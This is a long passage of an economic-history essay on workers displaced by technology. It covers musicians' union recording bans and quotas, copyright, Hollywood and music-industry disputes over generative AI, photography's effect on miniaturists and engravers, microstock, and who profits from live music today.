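The New York branch tried confrontation next. In 1936 it held a meeting of nearly 5,000 people and began a boycott of neighbourhood cinemas that had no musicians. Its members picketed through the winter, then concentrated on the RKO chain, which ran 28 theatres in the city. Two hundred members held a sit-in at the Palace, once the leading vaudeville theatre. The branch asked the union's 1937 convention for help, including a ban on recording, but the convention refused. On 8 July the branch called off the campaign without any lasting gains.

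### Refusing to make records

James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago branch and became national president in 1940, had a better argument than the advertisements. Unlike most workers who lose their jobs to a machine, musicians who made records were producing their own replacement, so they could refuse to supply it. Petrillo banned recording in Chicago in February 1937, although he knew the work might move to other cities. In August 1942 the national union stopped recording altogether.

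The ban lasted 27 months. It did little harm to the record companies at first, because they had seen it coming and stockpiled new recordings. They also reissued old recordings, and they recorded singers with vocal groups instead of bands until Petrillo warned the singers to stop. A wartime shortage of shellac would have limited their output anyway.

Competition between the companies eventually led them to settle. Decca settled in September 1943 and soon had almost all the new songs to itself. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year. A federal board ordered the musicians back to work, and President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, but Petrillo refused. By then the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca. In November 1944 the two companies gave in, fearing that more of their artists would leave.

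About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay the union a fee on each record, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc to five cents on a two-dollar one. The musicians on the records received their normal session pay but no share of the fee, because the union thought they already earned enough. The union divided the money among its branches, largely by membership, and the branches hired members to give free concerts and play for dances at places such as schools and veterans' hospitals. Some members complained that branches hired their favourites instead of people without work.

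The companies had objected to paying for musicians they had never employed. They had a point, since bars and radio stations had chosen to use records instead of bands. Petrillo himself said radio stations were his real target. But stations and jukebox owners paid nothing into the fund.

The fund took in a little over $4.5 million and spent nearly all of it between 1947 and 1950 on almost 19,000 performances. These provided more than 450,000 single engagements at about $10 each, or roughly two per union member over three years. The same money would have paid about 340 radio staff musicians for those three years.

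The fee also did not make bands more competitive. Leiter says it did not raise the price of records. Even if the companies had passed on all of it, the hypothetical bar in the section on jukeboxes would have paid at most 50 cents a night more for its records, far too little to save the band's job.

### What Congress did

Two laws then limited what the union could demand. The Lea Act of April 1946 made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, to pay for work nobody had done, or to pay a charge for using records. Petrillo tested the act by calling a strike of the three musicians at WAAF, a Chicago station that had refused to hire three more. Government lawyers told the court that the switchboard operator and another office worker had been doing the musicians' work since the strike began.

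The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1947, although a lower court later acquitted Petrillo for lack of proof. The union stopped collecting "standby" fees, which stations had paid for union musicians when amateurs or visiting bands played on the air. The law also made it easier for stations to keep cutting their staff musicians.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general labour law, threatened the fund. It required unions and employers to control any welfare fund jointly, and to spend the money only on employees of the companies that paid into it. Petrillo called a second recording ban on 1 January 1948. The companies had again built up stocks of recordings, and the two sides settled that December. Under the new agreement, the companies paid a similar levy to an independent trustee they chose, so Petrillo no longer controlled the money. The trustee kept funding free public concerts and could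 hire non-union musicians.

### Quotas for live music

Quotas aimed to keep musicians in ordinary jobs instead of paying for occasional extra ones. In 1937 the American union threatened a national radio strike. The networks and their affiliated stations, which were spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, agreed to spend another $2 million. That was more than the royalty fund later spent in an average year. But the Justice Department said the agreements were illegal, and the union could not renew them when they expired in 1940.

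Petrillo then demanded quotas from individual stations. If an affiliate refused, the union could stop famous bands from playing for its network, and then withdraw the network's own musicians. KSTP in St. Paul, Minnesota, accepted his terms only after an 11-month strike. Small independent stations that relied on records were harder to pressure, because the union had little to withhold from them.

In Britain, the Musicians' Union and the record companies instead limited how many hours of records the BBC could broadcast, an allowance known as needle time. In the mid-1960s the allowance was about five hours a day, so the BBC hired musicians to fill much of the remaining airtime, often with covers of current hits. This created work, but it depended on listeners having few other stations. From 1964, pirate stations on ships off the coast played records all day and drew large audiences. The restrictions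 ended in the late 1980s, after the same competition inquiry that opposed the rule about hiring musicians in dance halls.

Broadway's quotas have lasted longer. The New York branch's contract sets a minimum number of musicians for each theatre that stages musicals. In 2003 producers wanted to abolish these minimums and prepared to use computer-generated orchestras if the musicians went on strike. When the musicians did strike, producers could have replaced the orchestras, but actors and stagehands refused to cross the picket lines, and without a cast almost every musical closed for four days. The settlement kept the minimums but cut them in the largest theatres from 24–26 players to 18 or 19.

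### Copyright and the displaced musician

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the composer and bandleader John Philip Sousa predicted that phonographs and player pianos would discourage people from learning to play. He also complained that their makers used his marches without paying him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that a piano roll was not legally a copy of the music, so the makers owed composers nothing. In 1909, Congress required manufacturers to pay two cents for each roll or record. Once a composer had let one company record a piece, any other company could record it for the same fee.

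Sousa benefited as a composer, but the law gave the players in his band nothing. By the early 1950s, a bandleader's contract usually gave him a royalty on record sales, while the other musicians could count only on their session pay. Musicians who had lost jobs to records but had never made a record had no claim.

The union never pressed hard for a performers' royalty. Leiter explains that it wanted the money for members without work, whereas a royalty would normally go to the musicians on the records, who were already doing well. This is a general problem with using copyright to compensate people for a new technology, because copyright pays those whose past work is used, who are often not the people who lost their jobs.

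### Contracts about generative tools

Hollywood's unions have bargained directly over generative AI. Under the agreement that ended the screenwriters' 2023 strike, a studio cannot make a writer use AI, and AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work when the studio decides pay and credit. A studio therefore cannot hand a writer an AI-generated draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, a quota much like Broadway's.

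The actors' 2023 contract requires a performer's consent before a studio makes a digital replica. If the studio uses the replica in a production that the performer was hired for, it must pay the performer for the days they would otherwise have worked. This removes most of the wage savings from using a substitute, which neither the record levy nor the 1909 law did.

Both unions approved new four-year contracts in 2026, the writers in April and the actors in June, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Leaders of the actors' union say their contract adds protection against synthetic actors, which are characters made with AI. The deal was favoured on 91.42% of the ballots, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), an article in the union's magazine. Only about 19% of eligible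 members voted.

These contracts do more to protect jobs than the other measures against generative tools, and they probably work for the same reason as the radio quotas. A studio that needs human actors and writers for most of a production can't easily defy their unions over the rest. But the contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and people can watch AI-generated video made by others who haven't signed. The unions will have to bargain again in 2030, when studios may need their members less.

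Musicians would have less leverage in a recording ban today. Petrillo's bans put pressure on record companies because the companies would eventually run out of new songs. *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that Suno, whose system generates complete songs, has said in court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Suno would still have the models it has already trained if every musician stopped recording.

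### Licensing deals

The big record companies sued the music generators, then began making deals with them. In autumn 2025, Universal settled with Udio, Suno's rival, and Warner settled with Suno. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that Suno was training on Warner's recordings by September 2026. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, saying that its newest models rely indirectly on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

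In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner for keeping the money from these deals. The union relies on a rule in its contract with the companies about pay for "new uses" of recordings, according to Nyheter24's Swedish report *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026). Universal said it wanted to negotiate a settlement. Warner has asked the court to dismiss the case, as Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports.

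Even if the union wins, the money would go to musicians who played on the licensed recordings. A session player who gets fewer bookings because advertisers now use Suno would be paid only for old work, not for the lost bookings. The union's 1943 agreement instead gave the money to musicians who needed work, whether or not they had made a record.

Licences could even increase displacement, as payments for training data do in Luo and colleagues' model. Record companies' position is slightly different, because they do not set Suno's prices. But a company that earns money from both human recordings and generated songs has less reason than before to protect the human recordings.

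### What the courts have decided

By the end of October 2026, no American court had decided whether a music generator may train on recordings without permission. Suno argues that its training is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The court had not yet ruled on this in the record companies' first case against Suno, filed in June 2024 over about 560 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In September 2026 Universal and Sony brought a second suit over 60,202 more recordings.

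American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes. At that rate, the second suit alone could cost Suno about $9 billion. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Courts rarely award the maximum, but the risk gives an AI company a strong reason to buy licences before a judge rules.

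The main rulings so far concern text. In June 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated books counts as harm to authors under copyright law. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he also ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books, and the company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence. He thought authors in other cases could win by showing that a flood of AI-generated books would reduce their own sales.

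If other courts accept Chhabria's reasoning, displacement will become part of the legal test, but the damages would still go to copyright owners.

In September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. The start-up Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a rival search tool. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), and stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with the company it had copied from.

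Madigan, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the decision to matter for generative tools (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the law. Ross's tool found existing court opinions, while Suno's makes new songs, and the ruling does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing the Suno cases. In Europe, the German composers' society GEMA has won a case against Suno (Green, *Humans 1, AI 0*, 2026).

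If the owners win in America too, they could sell licences, as Warner has, or delay the generators by refusing to license their music. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes permission and payment as the old rule of the music business. But the 1909 law largely took away composers' right to refuse and left them with the payment. If Congress did the same for AI training, musicians and record companies could not use copyright to slow the generators.

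### Who else bore the cost

Critics point out that such measures often protected existing members from other musicians. In 1942 Petrillo made NBC cancel its broadcasts by a student orchestra from a summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan. NBC used its own studio orchestra instead and hired no extra musicians. The union kept school orchestras off the networks until 1947, and public anger over this helped the Lea Act pass. Programmes that featured amateur players had to pay standby fees, and some dropped the amateurs to avoid paying. The union's New York branch responded to sound films by raising its entry fee to $100 and admitting no more than 20 new members a month.

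The restrictions also hurt musicians who benefited from recording. Pessimists Archive says the union limited Hollywood players to nine hours of recording work a week. This may have spread the work among more musicians, but it held down the earnings of those who had finally found well-paid work. Symphony orchestras lost much of their income during the 1942 ban, although the union admitted that orchestral records put no one out of work.

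Leiter, though broadly sympathetic to the union, doubted that any fund could end unemployment among musicians while almost anyone who claimed to be a musician could join the union, because more people would join if they knew it looked after members without work. He thought some musicians should retrain. The New York limits prevented such an influx, but only by leaving newcomers to look for work without the union's help.

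Copyright disputes can also keep out newcomers, because small companies may not be able to afford them. Ross closed in 2021, a year after Thomson Reuters sued it, and blamed the cost of the case. Suno, by contrast, raised $400 million in 2026 while the record companies were still suing it.

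## Did painters, engravers and photographers go through the same thing?

Pictures, unlike live performances, already lasted, so the people who made them lost work differently from musicians and actors. Either a cheaper method came along, or other people offered to do the work for less. Cheaper methods created many more jobs than they removed in portraiture, but broke up the skilled trade of magazine engraving within about ten years. In stock photography, professionals were undercut by large numbers of amateurs more than by a new machine.

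### Portrait miniatures and photography

Before photography, people who wanted a portrait to carry or give away usually bought a miniature, a small watercolour often painted on ivory. In 1821 Raphaelle Peale of Philadelphia advertised his miniatures for $15 each.

The first commercial photographs were daguerreotypes, which fixed a portrait on a silvered copper plate. A small one cost about $2 in the 1840s and 1850s, according to Google Arts & Culture, which was still a luxury for a working family. A large plate could cost over $30, twice what Peale had charged for a miniature. Daguerreotypes had no colour unless somebody painted it on.

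*Dream machine* (2026), which compares the arrival of photography with that of generative AI, calls miniaturists the profession "most immediately wiped out". In Britain this took nearly twenty years. In *The development and growth of British photographic manufacturing and retailing 1839-1914*, Pritchard (2010) found from trade directories that London had fewer than twenty portrait studios until 1853, fourteen years after photography became public, and nearly 180 by 1859.

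Patents were part of the reason for the delay. The historian Bill Jay (1982) reports that a licence to make daguerreotypes in England cost about £200, and that William Henry Fox Talbot, who had patented a rival process, sued unlicensed photographers. In December 1854 a London studio owner won a case against Talbot, which left everyone free to use a newer and better process. By 1857 Lady Eastlake was complaining about the "petty dabblers" on every main street in London who would photograph a servant for a shilling (quoted in Purple Motes, *rapid rise of commercial photography*, 2008).

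Miniatures mostly disappeared from exhibitions over roughly the same period. Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, says the Royal Academy showed more than 200 by some thirty artists in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. Histories of photography often repeat a count of 300 in 1830 and about 30 in 1870. Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, says miniatures were a rare sight at the Academy by the late 1850s, while Quennell thinks they remained popular until the 1860s. Exhibition counts are a weak guide to the trade, though, because most miniatures probably went straight to the sitter's family.

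The census is a better guide to the new trade. Jay's figures for England and Wales are below. The 1891 total is calculated from the number of women and their share of the total.

| Year | Photographers | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 51 | 1 |
| 1861 | 2,957 | 168 |
| 1871 | 4,715 | 694 |
| 1881 | 6,661 | 1,309 |
| 1891 | about 10,600 | 2,469 |
| 1901 | 14,999 | 3,851 |
| 1911 | 16,915 | 5,016 |

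The Science and Media Museum points out that the 1851 census listed some photographers under other headings, such as "Daguerreotype Artists", so the first figure is almost certainly too low. Pritchard gives 2,534 for 1861. The counts also include some studio assistants and leave out the dentists and blacksmiths who took portraits on the side. These problems don't come close to reversing the trend, but they make Lady Eastlake's claim that "tens of thousands" were following the new business look like a guess.

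Nobody seems to have counted the miniaturists, but about thirty exhibited at the Academy. If fifty others worked in the trade for each of those thirty, there were about 1,500 in total, well below even Pritchard's count of photographers in 1861. So within about twenty years, photography very probably employed more portrait makers than it had displaced. Like weaving but unlike recording, photography needed more workers as demand grew, because everyone who wanted a portrait of themselves had to sit for a photographer.

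Painters took only some of the new jobs in photography. Time's *Photography* describes second-rate portrait painters taking up photography alongside clerks and tinkerers. Women made up a quarter of British photographers by 1901, and Jay notes that many owned their studios.

Many miniaturists coloured photographs instead. Lady Eastlake reported that every good studio employed artists for this and paid them at least £1 a day. She thought the results better than anything the weaker painters had managed alone, because they had always been good at tints but bad at heads. Lester, writing for a society of miniature painters, says miniaturists were forced into it. Both could be right, since the painters may have resented the work even if it paid well. *Harper's Weekly* wrote in 1857 that the portrait painter's vocation was "not gone but modified", in a passage that Fine Books & Collections reprints.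 Some studios sold ivorytypes, which were painted photographs and a more affordable alternative to ivory miniatures.

A few painters carried on. Charles Jones Basebe, who had painted Prince Albert, kept exhibiting until 1879 and left less than £300 when he died the next year. Four of his sons worked as photographers, at least for a time, according to Orams and Simkin's *Portraiture in Sussex*.

Miniatures came back into fashion in the 1890s, and a society for painting them began in 1896. In 1899 a magazine writer said the public no longer accepted a coloured photograph as a substitute for a painted miniature. Arthur Esme Collings, a photographer who sold miniatures, helped promote this view. That year he was the only person listed under "Miniature Painters" in the Sussex trade directory. The directory was incomplete, as Orams and Simkin list several others working in the county, but the revival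 was small beside a trade of 15,000 photographers. Miniature painting survives today as a luxury trade, in which a leading miniaturist can charge nearly £2,000 for a portrait.

### Wood engraving and halftone printing

A printing press can put ink on a spot or leave it white, but it can't print grey. So when a nineteenth-century magazine reproduced a painting or a photograph, wood engravers turned its greys into black and white by hand. They worked from a picture on a boxwood block, cutting away whatever should stay white and breaking up the greys into fine lines and dots. The block was as high as the metal type, so a printer could print pictures and words together.

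Wood engraving was dependable work and paid fairly well. According to Wagner's *The Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine* (1995), the United States had about 400 wood engravers in 1870, and the number then rose rapidly. Men usually served an apprenticeship of four to seven years, and the best earned about $40 a week in the 1880s.

Photography helped engravers before it replaced them. From about the 1860s, a camera could transfer any picture onto the block, which saved copying it by hand and gave engravers much more to reproduce. Engravers were still needed to cut the block, which the camera could not yet do.

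Halftone printing removed that step. A printer exposed a photograph onto a light-sensitive metal plate through a screen of tiny dots. Acid then ate away the light areas and left the dark ones raised to take the ink, as NC State University's *History of Periodical Illustration* explains. From a normal reading distance, the dots look like shades of grey. Line drawings were easier to reproduce because they had no greys, and printers had a photographic method for them by the 1870s, according to Commonplace.

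In 1893, a full-page wood engraving cost a magazine $300 and a halftone less than $20, according to a standard history of American magazines. These figures probably exaggerate the usual saving. When *Harper's Weekly* needed a large picture in a hurry, it split the block into eight or more pieces and had a different engraver finish each one overnight. If eight engravers each earned $40 for a six-day week, their wages for that night came to a little over $50. The $300 presumably bought much slower and finer work. Still, a halftone would have cost less than half as much as even the rush job.

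Readers complained that halftones were dull and grey, and so did engravers, who had an obvious interest in saying so. Stopping Time Art's *Wood Engraving Versus Metal Engraving* also says that in the 1880s an engraver could still produce a wider range of tones, and it attributes the halftone's success to cost. But Wagner adds that both the public and artists wanted faithful reproductions. A halftone copied the picture instead of interpreting it, as an engraver always did. By that measure the cheap product was better, so this case fits the first section's model less neatly than it seems to.

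An 1893 newspaper article, *Engraving for Magazines*, reports that one magazine, the *Century*, never considered cost when choosing between the two methods. The magazine kept Timothy Cole in Europe until 1910 to engrave Old Master paintings, and readers admired his engravings as works of art in themselves. His engravings were featured, but most engravings were incidental, and for those publishers bought the cheapest acceptable version.

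Photographic reproduction replaced wood engraving quickly. Cooper Union, a New York college that had trained more than 200 women as wood engravers by 1880, dropped the subject in 1890 and taught pen-and-ink drawing for photographic reproduction instead. A price war between magazines then gave publishers more reason to cut costs, and by 1894 *Harper's* had dismissed about half its engravers. In London, the social investigator Charles Booth concluded that "no other occupation has suffered more" from new inventions (quoted in COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes*).

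The United States still had 145 wood engraving firms in 1900, mostly producing advertisements and catalogues. Wagner doesn't say how many people worked in them, or how many the trade employed at its peak. It is fair to say that most of the jobs disappeared, but nobody can calculate a percentage without those figures.

Individual careers are easier to follow. Early halftone plates needed touching up, and Hiram Merrill, a *Harper's* engraver, learned to polish the dark areas and cut out the whites. He became one of the best in the country at it but found it boring. Alice Barber Stephens gave up engraving after about twenty years and spent the next thirty as an illustrator. Engravers with good art training could paint, but the rest had to look for other work, and Wagner says that some very skilled people never found steady jobs and became drifters. In London, Clemence Housman lost her job at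 a firm that owed her £100 in wages. She then engraved for publishers of fine books, helped by a brother who designed them.

*The Future of Wood-Engraving*, an 1898 article in *The Studio*, blamed the engravers themselves. It argued that their craft became a mechanical device once they agreed to imitate brushstrokes and pen lines. The argument has some merit, because a camera could copy a painting but could not design a picture. Magazines were paying for copies, though, so an engraver who refused to make them in 1880 would have lost his job fifteen years sooner.

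### Low-priced stock photography

Stock photography was itself a cheap substitute for commissioned work, because clients could license an existing picture instead of hiring a photographer to take a new one. In the 1970s photographers earned a little extra by leaving unused pictures from commissions with an agency, and some later made a full-time career of stock, according to Selling Stock's *Are Photographers Leaving The Stock Business?*. Pickerell (2020) explains in *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators* that fees depended on how the client would use the picture, with separate rates for uses such as advertisements, brochures and textbooks.

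Professional photographers' customers created the cheaper substitute. A group of graphic designers had been swapping pictures for free, and their exchange grew into iStockphoto, a website where anybody could sell photographs. In a 2006 *Wired* article, reposted in part by the travel blog *World Map by Population*, Jeff Howe described a client named Menashe who had spent weeks negotiating with a professional, Mark Harmel. The day she called off the deal, she licensed 56 pictures from iStockphoto for about $1 each.

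Established agencies had not expected much from such sites. Selling Stock's *Stock Photography* estimates that iStockphoto's revenue in 2005 was only about $6 million. Many of the site's customers had never been able to afford ordinary stock pictures, just as many early filmgoers had seldom been to a theatre. In February 2006 Getty Images, a leading agency, bought iStockphoto for $50 million.

Prices at the top of the market then fell sharply. By about 2012, Getty had to license roughly 17 pictures to earn what a single licence had brought in during 2003, according to Selling Stock's *Decline In Return-Per-Image*. Revenue from its premium collection fell from $561 million in 2007 to $300 million in 2012. Clients were licensing more pictures, but not nearly enough to make up for the lower prices. The 2008 recession must explain some of the drop in revenue.

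Heller, who licensed pictures through his own website, argued that cheap sites need not hurt professionals. He said a picture researcher's time costs far more than a licence, so a buyer who finds the right photograph will pay $50 for it without much thought. He was probably right about the cost of time, but that also helped the cheap sites, which had good search tools and fixed prices that avoided the kind of haggling that had just taken Menashe weeks.

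Photographers reacted by producing many more pictures, which added to the glut. Selling Stock reports that most established professionals' income fell substantially, but it gives no average. Some successful amateurs bought equipment and turned professional, but their revenue soon fell too, while the agencies grew, according to Selling Stock's *After the Microstock Revolution*. In *Leading Photographers Say Microstock Revenue Falling*, Pickerell (2013) reports that several of the biggest producers told him their income from three of the four main cheap sites fell by 25% to 30% in 2012. Growth at the fourth, Shutterstock, did not make up the difference.

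Selling Stock's *Going Pro* estimates that photographers who sold only through iStockphoto earned perhaps $2.60 a download. At that rate, a photographer needed more than 19,000 downloads a year to bring in $50,000, before paying for cameras or models. A designer who sold holiday pictures in the evenings didn't need to earn nearly that much from photography.

Stock photography is the most recent of the three cases but has the weakest evidence. Nearly all of it comes from one trade newsletter, whose main writer has advised photographers on fees since 1989 and clearly sympathises with them. There is no reliable count of how many people made a living from stock before or after amateurs entered the market. No study followed those who gave up, whereas federal investigators did follow Washington's cinema musicians. Anyone using later figures will also have to separate the effect of amateurs from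 that of AI image generators, which now compete with both professionals and amateurs.

### Why the results differed

Portrait and stock photographers used much the same machine, but portrait photography grew for at least sixty years while stock photo prices collapsed. This was partly because their customers wanted different things. A portrait is worth little to anyone except the sitter's friends and family, so a photographer could not resell it to other customers. A picture of a smiling office worker is a non-rival good, like a record, and the same one will do for thousands of companies.

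Amateurs alone don't explain the decline of professional photography. Kodak began selling a camera in 1888 that needed no skill, and within a few years amateur photographers far outnumbered professionals. The number of professionals in England and Wales still grew by about 40% in the 1890s. Growth slowed to 13% in the following decade, possibly because families were taking their own pictures. But amateurs had no practical way of selling to a magazine in another country, and this protected professionals until websites began handling the search, payment and delivery.

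Engraving differs from both because readers bought magazines, not engravings, and the publisher chose how to make the pictures, much as a bar owner chose between a band and a jukebox. The artists who drew the originals still had work, at least at first, and some engravers took up drawing too. Cheaper printing must also have led to more pictures in print and more work for illustrators and press photographers, but without counts we can't tell whether those jobs outnumbered the engravers' jobs.

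Miniaturists and engravers had an advantage over cinema musicians because the early substitutes for their work had faults that their skills could fix, whereas a film with a recorded score needed nothing from a pianist. Photography studios hired painters to add colour, and printers hired engravers to repair plates. For as long as those faults lasted, many could move into the trade that had displaced them.

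## Why did live performance survive, and who earns from it?

Live music now brings in record sums, which is hard to reconcile with a history of musicians losing work to recordings. Live Nation (2026), the world's largest concert promoter, reported 2025 revenue of $25.2 billion and total attendance of 159 million at 55,000 shows. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.1 billion, 19% more than a year earlier (Lind, 2026, *Driven By Global Growth, Live Nation Posts $10.1B In Q3 Revenue*). The company expects attendance of nearly 180 million for 2026.

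One company can grow by opening or buying venues, as Live Nation has. The trade magazine Pollstar tracks the world's 100 biggest tours, whoever promotes them, and its figures are less dramatic. Pollstar's *2025 Year End Business Analysis* (2025) puts these tours' ticket revenue at $8.9 billion for 2025, down 6.1% from a record $9.5 billion in 2024. *Mid-Year Business Analysis* (Allen and Gensler, 2026) reports revenue of $3.16 billion and sales of 26.3 million tickets for the six months to mid-May 2026. Both are records for that half of Pollstar's year, although revenue in North America rose by only 0.1%.

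Even the 2025 total was 60.8% higher than in 2019. Most of the increase came from higher ticket prices, since the average price rose 38%, to $132.62, while the number of tickets sold rose about 17%. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so revenue from the biggest tours still grew after inflation.

Some of what the industry counts as live entertainment is recorded. In *The Biz*, Lind (2026) lists Sphere Entertainment, which runs a giant domed venue in Las Vegas, among the "major players across the live industry". The company had revenue of $274.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, and one of its greatest successes has been showing the 1939 film *The Wizard of Oz*.

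### How much work the revenue supports

Revenue is a poor measure of how many musicians have work. Pollstar's totals imply that the top 100 acts played about 3,500 shows in 2025. Britain's small music venues put on more live music events than that every two weeks.

The biggest acts also seem to be playing fewer shows to more people. According to TheWrap's *Taking a Beat on Live Entertainment* (2025), the average number of tickets sold per show on the top 100 tours rose 50.5% between 2019 and 2025. If that figure and Pollstar's totals cover the same tours, the number of shows fell by about a fifth while attendance grew. The number of shows picked up again in the first half of 2026.

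A count of working musicians over the past century would be more useful, but union rolls include many people who earn their living elsewhere, and censuses keep changing their categories. Britain does have figures for a rough comparison. In 1928 cinemas alone provided at least 16,000 full-time jobs for musicians, or about 36 for every 100,000 people. Music Venue Trust's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which covers 801 small venues across the United Kingdom, counts 1.06 million appearances by individual performers in a year. If a full-time musician plays 150 nights a year, those appearances equal full-time work for about 7,000 people, or 10 for every 100,000.

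The comparison is uneven because small venues are only one part of today's market, which also includes orchestras, theatres, weddings, pubs and arenas. But these other sources would have to provide about two and a half times as much work as small venues do for today's market to match what cinemas alone offered per head in 1928, and musicians then also had jobs outside cinemas.

### How unequally acts share the money

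Most of the evidence on who earns money from concerts comes from the Princeton economist Alan Krueger, who used Pollstar's box-office records. He and Marie Connolly found that the top 1% of artists took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003 (quoted in Econlib, 2007). An extract from Krueger's later book puts their share at 60% in the late 2010s (*Scaling peaks*, Outlook Business).

The table shows what these shares would mean if 1,000 acts divided $100 million of ticket revenue.

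| | 1982 | 1987 | 2003 | Late 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% | 26% | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| Share of the top 5% | 62% | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| Each of the top 10 acts | $2.6 million | $4.0 million | $5.6 million | $6.0 million |
| Each of the next 40 | $900,000 | $875,000 | $700,000 | $625,000 |
| Each of the other 950 | $40,000 | $26,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 |

Both the small acts and those just below the very top lost share. But real concert revenue has grown, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower earnings. If real revenue had grown to two and a half times its 1982 level, the bottom 950 acts would be earning about what they did then.

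The increase between 1982 and 1987 is suspiciously fast, and part of it may come from changes in reporting. Connolly and Krueger (2005), in *Rockonomics*, warn that many more concerts were reported to Pollstar as the 1980s went on, while major acts were more likely to be in the data throughout. Adding small acts raises the share of the top 1% even if nobody's income changes. The top 1% of 100 major acts is one act, but if 900 small acts are added, it is ten. The 1987 figure is also worldwide, whereas Connolly and Krueger's sample covers only the United States. A rise from 40% to 60% over thirty years is therefore a safer estimate than a rise from 26% to 60%, though it is still large. The data also leave out most bands that play in pubs.

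Bands also take home only part of the ticket revenue. In a typical contract described by Connolly and Krueger, the promoter guarantees the band the first $100,000 of ticket sales. The next $72,500 covers the promoter's expenses and a minimum profit, and the band gets 85% of anything above that. If sales reach $300,000, the band receives about $208,000 and pays for its own travel. If they reach only $120,000, the band still gets $100,000 and the promoter loses $30,000, so few promoters will offer this guarantee to an unknown band.

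Promoters make little profit from concerts. In 2025 Live Nation kept 3.3% of its concert revenue as operating profit, by its own adjusted measure. Its ticketing and sponsorship businesses together made almost three times as much profit from about a fifth of the revenue.

### Small venues

The average venue in the Music Venue Trust's survey holds 316 people and charges £11.56 for a ticket. Across all 801 venues, live music brought in £179 million in the year and cost £256 million. 53.8% of the venues made no profit.

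The £77 million gap makes these concerts look worse than they are, because the income figure is almost exactly the venues' total ticket sales and leaves out the drinks that concertgoers bought. An owner who dropped the bands would lose much of that bar money too. Bar owners made the same calculation about jukeboxes. Overall, these venues were slightly profitable, with an average profit margin of 2.5%.

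Ticket sales leave very little for the musicians. The average ticketed show draws 122 people, who pay about £1,410 in total, and the average live music event has 8.6 performers. If the performers received all of this money, they would get £164 each, slightly less than the £167.16 that the Musicians' Union recommends for an evening in a pub. The venue would then have no ticket income left for staff, rent or the tax on the tickets.

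Employment at the venues fell by 19.8% in a year, from 30,865 people to 24,742. The Music Venue Trust blames higher payroll and property taxes. It campaigns for lower taxes and a levy on arena tickets, so it has reason to stress the damage. But the timing fits its explanation, since the payroll tax rose at the start of that financial year and recordings had not suddenly improved. The count doesn't separate musicians from bar staff, door staff and engineers, so it doesn't show how many musicians lost work.

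These venues each had 13% more visits on average, and the number of ticketed music events rose from 91,149 to 95,696. The number of venues trading fell by only nine in a year, the slowest decline since 2018, because 78 closed or stopped qualifying while 69 were newly recognised.

Touring has shrunk more than the number of venues has. More than 175 towns and cities no longer get regular visits from national tours, which now go mainly to London, Manchester, Glasgow and a few other large cities. Touring theatre companies stopped visiting small American towns in much the same way, as the first section's model predicts.

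Pollstar's figures by venue size show the same pattern. Average revenue per show at venues with 750 seats or fewer fell by 18.6% over three years, to $10,627. At stadiums, it rose by 19% in 2025 alone, to $7.11 million.

### Why people still pay to go

Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, says that in a world of "AI-generated everything", the one thing nobody can replicate is "being there". His company profits from ticket sales, but people without that interest say similar things. *The Internet's Influence on the Production and Consumption of Culture*, an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, puts live performance among the activities least exposed to the internet, because no digital copy satisfies the desire to see a dancer or hear music in the room.

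Seeing performers in person probably does matter to audiences, but it doesn't fully explain why live performance survived. Vaudeville audiences had that too, and most of them left for the cinema, where they could still sit in a crowd. A club with 122 people in it offers a much closer view of the band than a stadium does, so if being there were enough, small venues should be doing at least as well as large ones.

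Unlike the dance band's audience, a stadium audience comes to see a particular performer. Perri (2005), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, points out that a band could sing and play as well as the Rolling Stones without being worth as much to the public. Connolly and Krueger similarly say that loyal fans give a band some of the pricing power of a monopolist. A fan who wants to see Beyoncé will not accept another good singer at half the price, so cheap substitutes do not replace her as they replaced dance bands.

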